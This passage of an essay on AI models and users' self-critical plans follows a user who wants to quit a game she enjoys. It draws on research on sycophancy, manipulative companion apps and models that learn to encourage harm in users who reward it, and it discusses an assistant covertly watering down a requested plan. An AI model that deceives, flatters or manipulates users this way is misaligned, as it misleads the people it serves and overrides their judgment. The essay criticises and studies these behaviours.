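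An assistant that secretly weakens Nadia's plan gives her no reasons to inspect and reject, as it would if it openly sided with the habit. It resembles the friend who secretly threw away Emily's re-enrolment form, and its good intentions do little to excuse it. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi defends the view that paternalism is wrong because it fails to respect a person's rational will. The paternalist substitutes his own, presumably better, judgment for hers about what to pursue or how to pursue it. By weakening the plan, the assistant replaces both Nadia's goal and the means she asked for.

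It could also hurt her. When the plan fails, Nadia will probably conclude that she couldn't keep to a strict plan and must have less willpower than she thought. The assistant will then have given her false evidence for more of the unfair self-criticism it wanted to protect her from.

The developers' rules are clearer about concealment than about anything else in her case. Under Anthropic's constitution, it is dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Clubic reports that the new Model Spec forbids using what the model knows about a user to steer the answers it gives her without her knowledge.

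An assistant can still recommend a gentler plan if it says that it is doing so. It could tell Nadia that it has allowed two evenings of play a week because it thinks a complete ban would be harder to keep, and offer the complete ban as well. The assistant can check its plan by asking whether it would be willing to tell her the reason for each step.

### The case for speaking up

A good friend who heard Nadia call her evenings wasted would probably say, "But you love that game, and you're in a much better mood afterwards." The friend wouldn't need to be certain, since friends often offer such remarks just as something to consider, and most people would want them to. If an assistant has the same thought but doesn't say it, Nadia may give up something good because nobody mentioned the obvious point in its favour.

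The other argument concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user who has condemned herself may want to hear that she is right, and an assistant that agrees without grounds is being sycophantic even though it isn't praising her. Something similar happened at OpenAI, which in April 2025 withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the model had become too sycophantic. The company later explained that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions.

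Research on sycophancy has concentrated on replies that are too kind. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, their term for protecting a user's self-image too much. The 11 models they tested protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people who answered the same requests for advice. When the team described a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases.

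The second result suggests that a model's verdict depends a good deal on who is asking. It might also depend on how harshly the person describes herself. A measure of whether a model protects someone's self-image could miss this, because agreeing that Nadia is lazy doesn't protect hers. ELEPHANT also checks whether a model accepts the assumptions in a question, which could catch it. Training a model only to give fewer compliments might leave this kind of agreement untouched. On October 29, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 for some users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That could improve answers to people who boast without helping people like Nadia.

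Researchers could easily test a model for sycophancy by writing pairs of messages that describe the same evenings spent playing a game, with the same hours, enjoyment and effects on sleep. In one message the user thinks the game is a fine way to relax, and in the other she calls it pathetic. The researchers would then ask the model how worthwhile the time is. Its answers could reasonably differ a little, since the user's disapproval is some evidence against the habit. But if it praised the time in one conversation and deplored it in the other, it would just be agreeing with the user.

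Opponents of speaking up can accept all this and still argue that the third response is enough to avoid sycophancy. An assistant that writes the plan and leaves out the insults hasn't agreed with anything, just as a locksmith who changes your locks hasn't endorsed your opinion of your former flatmate. Opponents can also say that a friend has known Nadia for years and will be there next month to see how the plan went, while an assistant may have read two messages.

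That reply works if Nadia has asked only for a plan, but less well if she has also given a reason for it, as she did when she called the time wasted. If a locksmith is told that the flatmate still has a key but can see that key hanging in the hall, he should probably mention it. The assistant has similar evidence, because Nadia said she enjoys the game and couldn't name any harm. It can repeat her words to her without having known her for years.

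### The case against speaking up

Nadia asked how to quit, not whether she should. Questioning her decision can annoy her, just as it can be annoying to announce a diet and have a relative say you look fine. It can also do harm if she decided carefully and is now wavering, because the assistant would be giving her the excuse her resolution was meant to protect her from.

The assistant also knows very little about Nadia. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes antipaternalists who argue that what looks like a mistake from outside may not be one, since "maybe people really like brownies and fudge". They also doubt that would-be helpers know enough to do better. People usually use this argument to defend pleasures against reformers, but it also applies to Nadia's wish to quit. The assistant thinks she is too hard on herself, but she may really prefer a life with less farming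 in it.

Nadia might also think less for herself if the assistant gave her the answer. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* gives the example of someone who accepts a car recommendation from well-designed software. She may get a better car than she would have chosen, but she gets no practice in weighing the trade-offs or asking herself what matters to her. If an assistant told Nadia that her evenings were fine, she might keep a good habit but be no better at assessing the next one.

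Supporters of speaking up have a fair answer to each of these objections. Nadia can ignore a sentence that comes after the plan. The assistant's ignorance is a reason to be brief and tentative, and to ask a question before giving an opinion, but it isn't obviously a reason to stay silent. Stating a reason is different from recommending a car, because Nadia still has to decide how much weight to give the reason. An assistant that only writes the plan arguably engages her judgment less, since it gives her no new reason to consider.

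How confident the assistant should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose hearing the case for the game would gain Nadia some benefit *B* if her self-criticism is mistaken, and do her some harm *H* if it is right. If *p* is the probability that she is mistaken, speaking up helps on average when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

In the last section's invented example, *p* was 0.6 under one assumption and 0.43 under another. Speaking up is worthwhile if the harm is less than 1.5 times the benefit when *p* is 0.6, or less than about three-quarters of the benefit when *p* is 0.43. If Nadia was right, a mild question does less harm than advice, so the assistant can ask one on weaker evidence.

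The argument from scale is harder to answer. If a friend misjudges Nadia, her other friends may make different mistakes, but an assistant used by millions of people tends to repeat the same one. Suppose a million users write messages like Nadia's, and the developer assumes that 600,000 are mistaken when the true number is 430,000. An assistant that always defends the habit will defend it to 570,000 people who were right to want to quit. These errors don't cancel out, and because the users never meet, perhaps nobody will notice that they all received the same advice.

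But an assistant that always writes the plan without comment repeats its errors just as often, and in the same example it helps 430,000 people give up something that was good for them. Scale alone is no reason to prefer either policy, but it is a strong reason for developers to find out which error is more common and to prefer replies that work tolerably well whether or not the self-criticism is right. A question meets this standard better than advice because the assistant can write a different second message to a user who mentions the piano than to one who says she can't think of anything she would rather do.

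### How assistants change what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that an assistant can't keep its influence out of the conversation, though both sides sometimes write as if it could. They say people form many of their preferences while choosing, acting and answering questions, so even asking people what they want can change what they want. They want developers to control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, and to keep the resulting changes coherent, free of manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection.

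Their paper is conceptual, but some of the psychology it reviews applies to Nadia. People often come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If Nadia is unsure about the game and adopts a strict plan, quitting may lower her opinion of it. If she later tells the assistant that she was right all along, that would be weak evidence that she was.

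Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse after reconsidering what matters from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. An assistant can make an endorsed change more likely by giving Nadia reasons she can check herself, such as how well she sleeps after playing in the evening. If it repeats its opinion every night, drift becomes more likely.

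In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an Anthropic study that used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Roughly one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort someone's value judgments. Rates of disempowerment were higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, which include Nadia's question.

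One in 2,100 is a small share, but it would mean nearly 500 conversations in every million. It measures only *potential* harm, since the researchers couldn't follow the users afterwards. More troubling, people gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to ordinary ones. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs that they had acted in ways they didn't recognise as their own.

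So a developer can't find the best reply to Nadia by checking which one users like at the time. In separate experiments, Cheng and other colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Nadia might well approve of an assistant whether it agreed with her guilt or excused her from it.

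HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) measures how well assistants support human agency in six ways, including whether they ask clarifying questions and avoid manipulating users' values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Developers who train a model to care about users' well-being may therefore need to watch for this problem in particular, though one benchmark isn't enough to show that the caring causes it.

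### When the habit is the assistant

Suppose Nadia spends her hour talking to the assistant itself. She enjoys the conversations, calls them a waste of time, and asks for help stopping. Everything said in favour of the farming game may also be true of these conversations, but now the assistant, or at least its developer, has a conflict of interest. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising generally earns more when people keep coming back.

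OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section to the Model Spec in October 2025 discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives.

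These are sensible commitments, but they don't remove the problem. OpenAI's promise depends on what counts as "non-beneficial", and the user and the assistant disagree about this when she thinks her time is wasted and the assistant suspects that it isn't. A company might sincerely believe that her evening conversations are good for her and still be wrong.

There is evidence that commercial and training incentives can lead systems to treat users badly. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied popular AI companion apps and found that the apps often responded to goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making users feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these messages kept people talking longer. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some models learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who would reward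 it, while behaving well with everyone else. A model could therefore learn to defend itself to the users who most want a reason to stay, even if nobody at the company intended it.

We can't tell from research on heavy chatbot use which users should stop. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each person used it, and lonely people may have more free evenings.

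The safest rule is that an assistant should not side with a person's habit of using it. It can write the plan, include steps that work without it, and decline to call Nadia pathetic. If she asks directly whether the conversations are good for her, it can give her the considerations for and against, tell her that its maker benefits when she keeps using it, and suggest that she ask someone who doesn't benefit.

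Under this rule, some people will give up a harmless habit of talking to an assistant because it wouldn't defend the habit, and for a housebound person that may be a real loss. But her friends, her doctor or another company's product can still argue for keeping it, whereas few people are in a position to notice an assistant's self-interested advice in a private conversation. The rule should also cover less obvious cases, such as a plan for quitting the farming game that has Nadia "check in" with the assistant every evening at eight. That plan might replace the game with a habit of using the assistant.

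### Three replies to Nadia

Each of the three views about considered judgment suggests a different reply.

If a person's considered judgment should be followed, the assistant could write:

> You could delete the game tonight and sign out of the account, so that reinstalling it takes some effort. You could also decide now what you'll do at eight tomorrow, and put the book or your shoes where you'd normally leave the tablet. You may want to play by then, but you won't need to decide again. If you want to change the plan, Saturday morning would be a good time to do it.

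This reply respects Nadia's decision and helps her keep to it whatever her mood at eight, without calling the hour wasted. But if her judgment is wrong, the reply will help her act on the mistake, and she may not reconsider before Saturday.

If a considered judgment can be the mistake, the assistant could add its doubts after the plan:

> A strict plan would be to delete the game tonight, sign out of the account, and choose something else to do at eight. But I'm not sure you need to quit, since you say you enjoy the game and it isn't hurting your sleep, work or friendships. An hour of rest isn't wasted just because you have nothing to show for it. If there's something you'd rather do with the time, I'd go ahead with the plan. Otherwise, it might be better to keep playing and try not to feel guilty about it.

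Here the assistant openly sides with the habit but still includes the plan. If Nadia replies that she wants to learn the piano, she has lost fifteen seconds to the doubt. The danger is that if she was hoping for an excuse, she may never answer the question.

If neither the judgment nor the habit takes priority, the assistant shouldn't treat what she says at eleven as the whole story:

> I can't tell you whether the hour is wasted, but I can help you find out what you think of it before and after you play. For the next week, you could write one line just before you play about what you want from the evening and another at eleven about how it went, then read them all together on Saturday morning. If you'd rather stop now, you could delete the game and sign out of the account tonight, with the rule that you can reverse that decision on any morning but not in the evening.

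This reply takes both sides into account and still provides a way to quit. It is also the most work for Nadia, who asked for a plan and was given a week of note-taking. If her conflict comes mostly from other people's opinion of video games, the notes may lead her to take that opinion more seriously than it deserves.

### A trial of the replies

The trials described in earlier sections would compare people who keep a habit with people who quit. To choose between replies, researchers would randomly assign the reply and let people do what they liked afterwards. They could recruit adults who say they want to give up a legal habit they enjoy, and tell them that they might receive different styles of advice. They would exclude people with signs of an eating disorder, depression or a dependence on drugs. Each participant would then get one of four replies: the plan alone, or a version of one of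 the three above, adapted to their habit. (The plan alone would also leave out the first reply's advice not to reconsider in the evening.)

A single message probably has a small effect, so the trial would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 for four groups. To find out whether the best reply differs between people whose self-criticism is mistaken and people whose isn't, they would need about four times as many, even if the two kinds of people were equally common and the difference were just as large. Researchers could recruit that many in a week through an assistant with millions of users.

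The researchers should measure sleep, mood, guilt, friendships and what people did with the time after a month, six months and two years. They should also ask people whether, in hindsight, they were glad to have received that reply. Ratings on the night would be useful mainly for seeing how badly they predict the later answers. An independent group should run the trial if any of the habits involve using the developer's own product.

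If the replies with a question or an openly stated doubt left people better off than the plan alone, without making those who were right to quit more likely to abandon the attempt, assistants would have good reason to speak up by default. If people who were right to quit did noticeably worse, developers should tell their assistants to write the plan and wait to be asked. The researchers couldn't reasonably test the quietly weakened plan, because they would have to mislead the people who received it.
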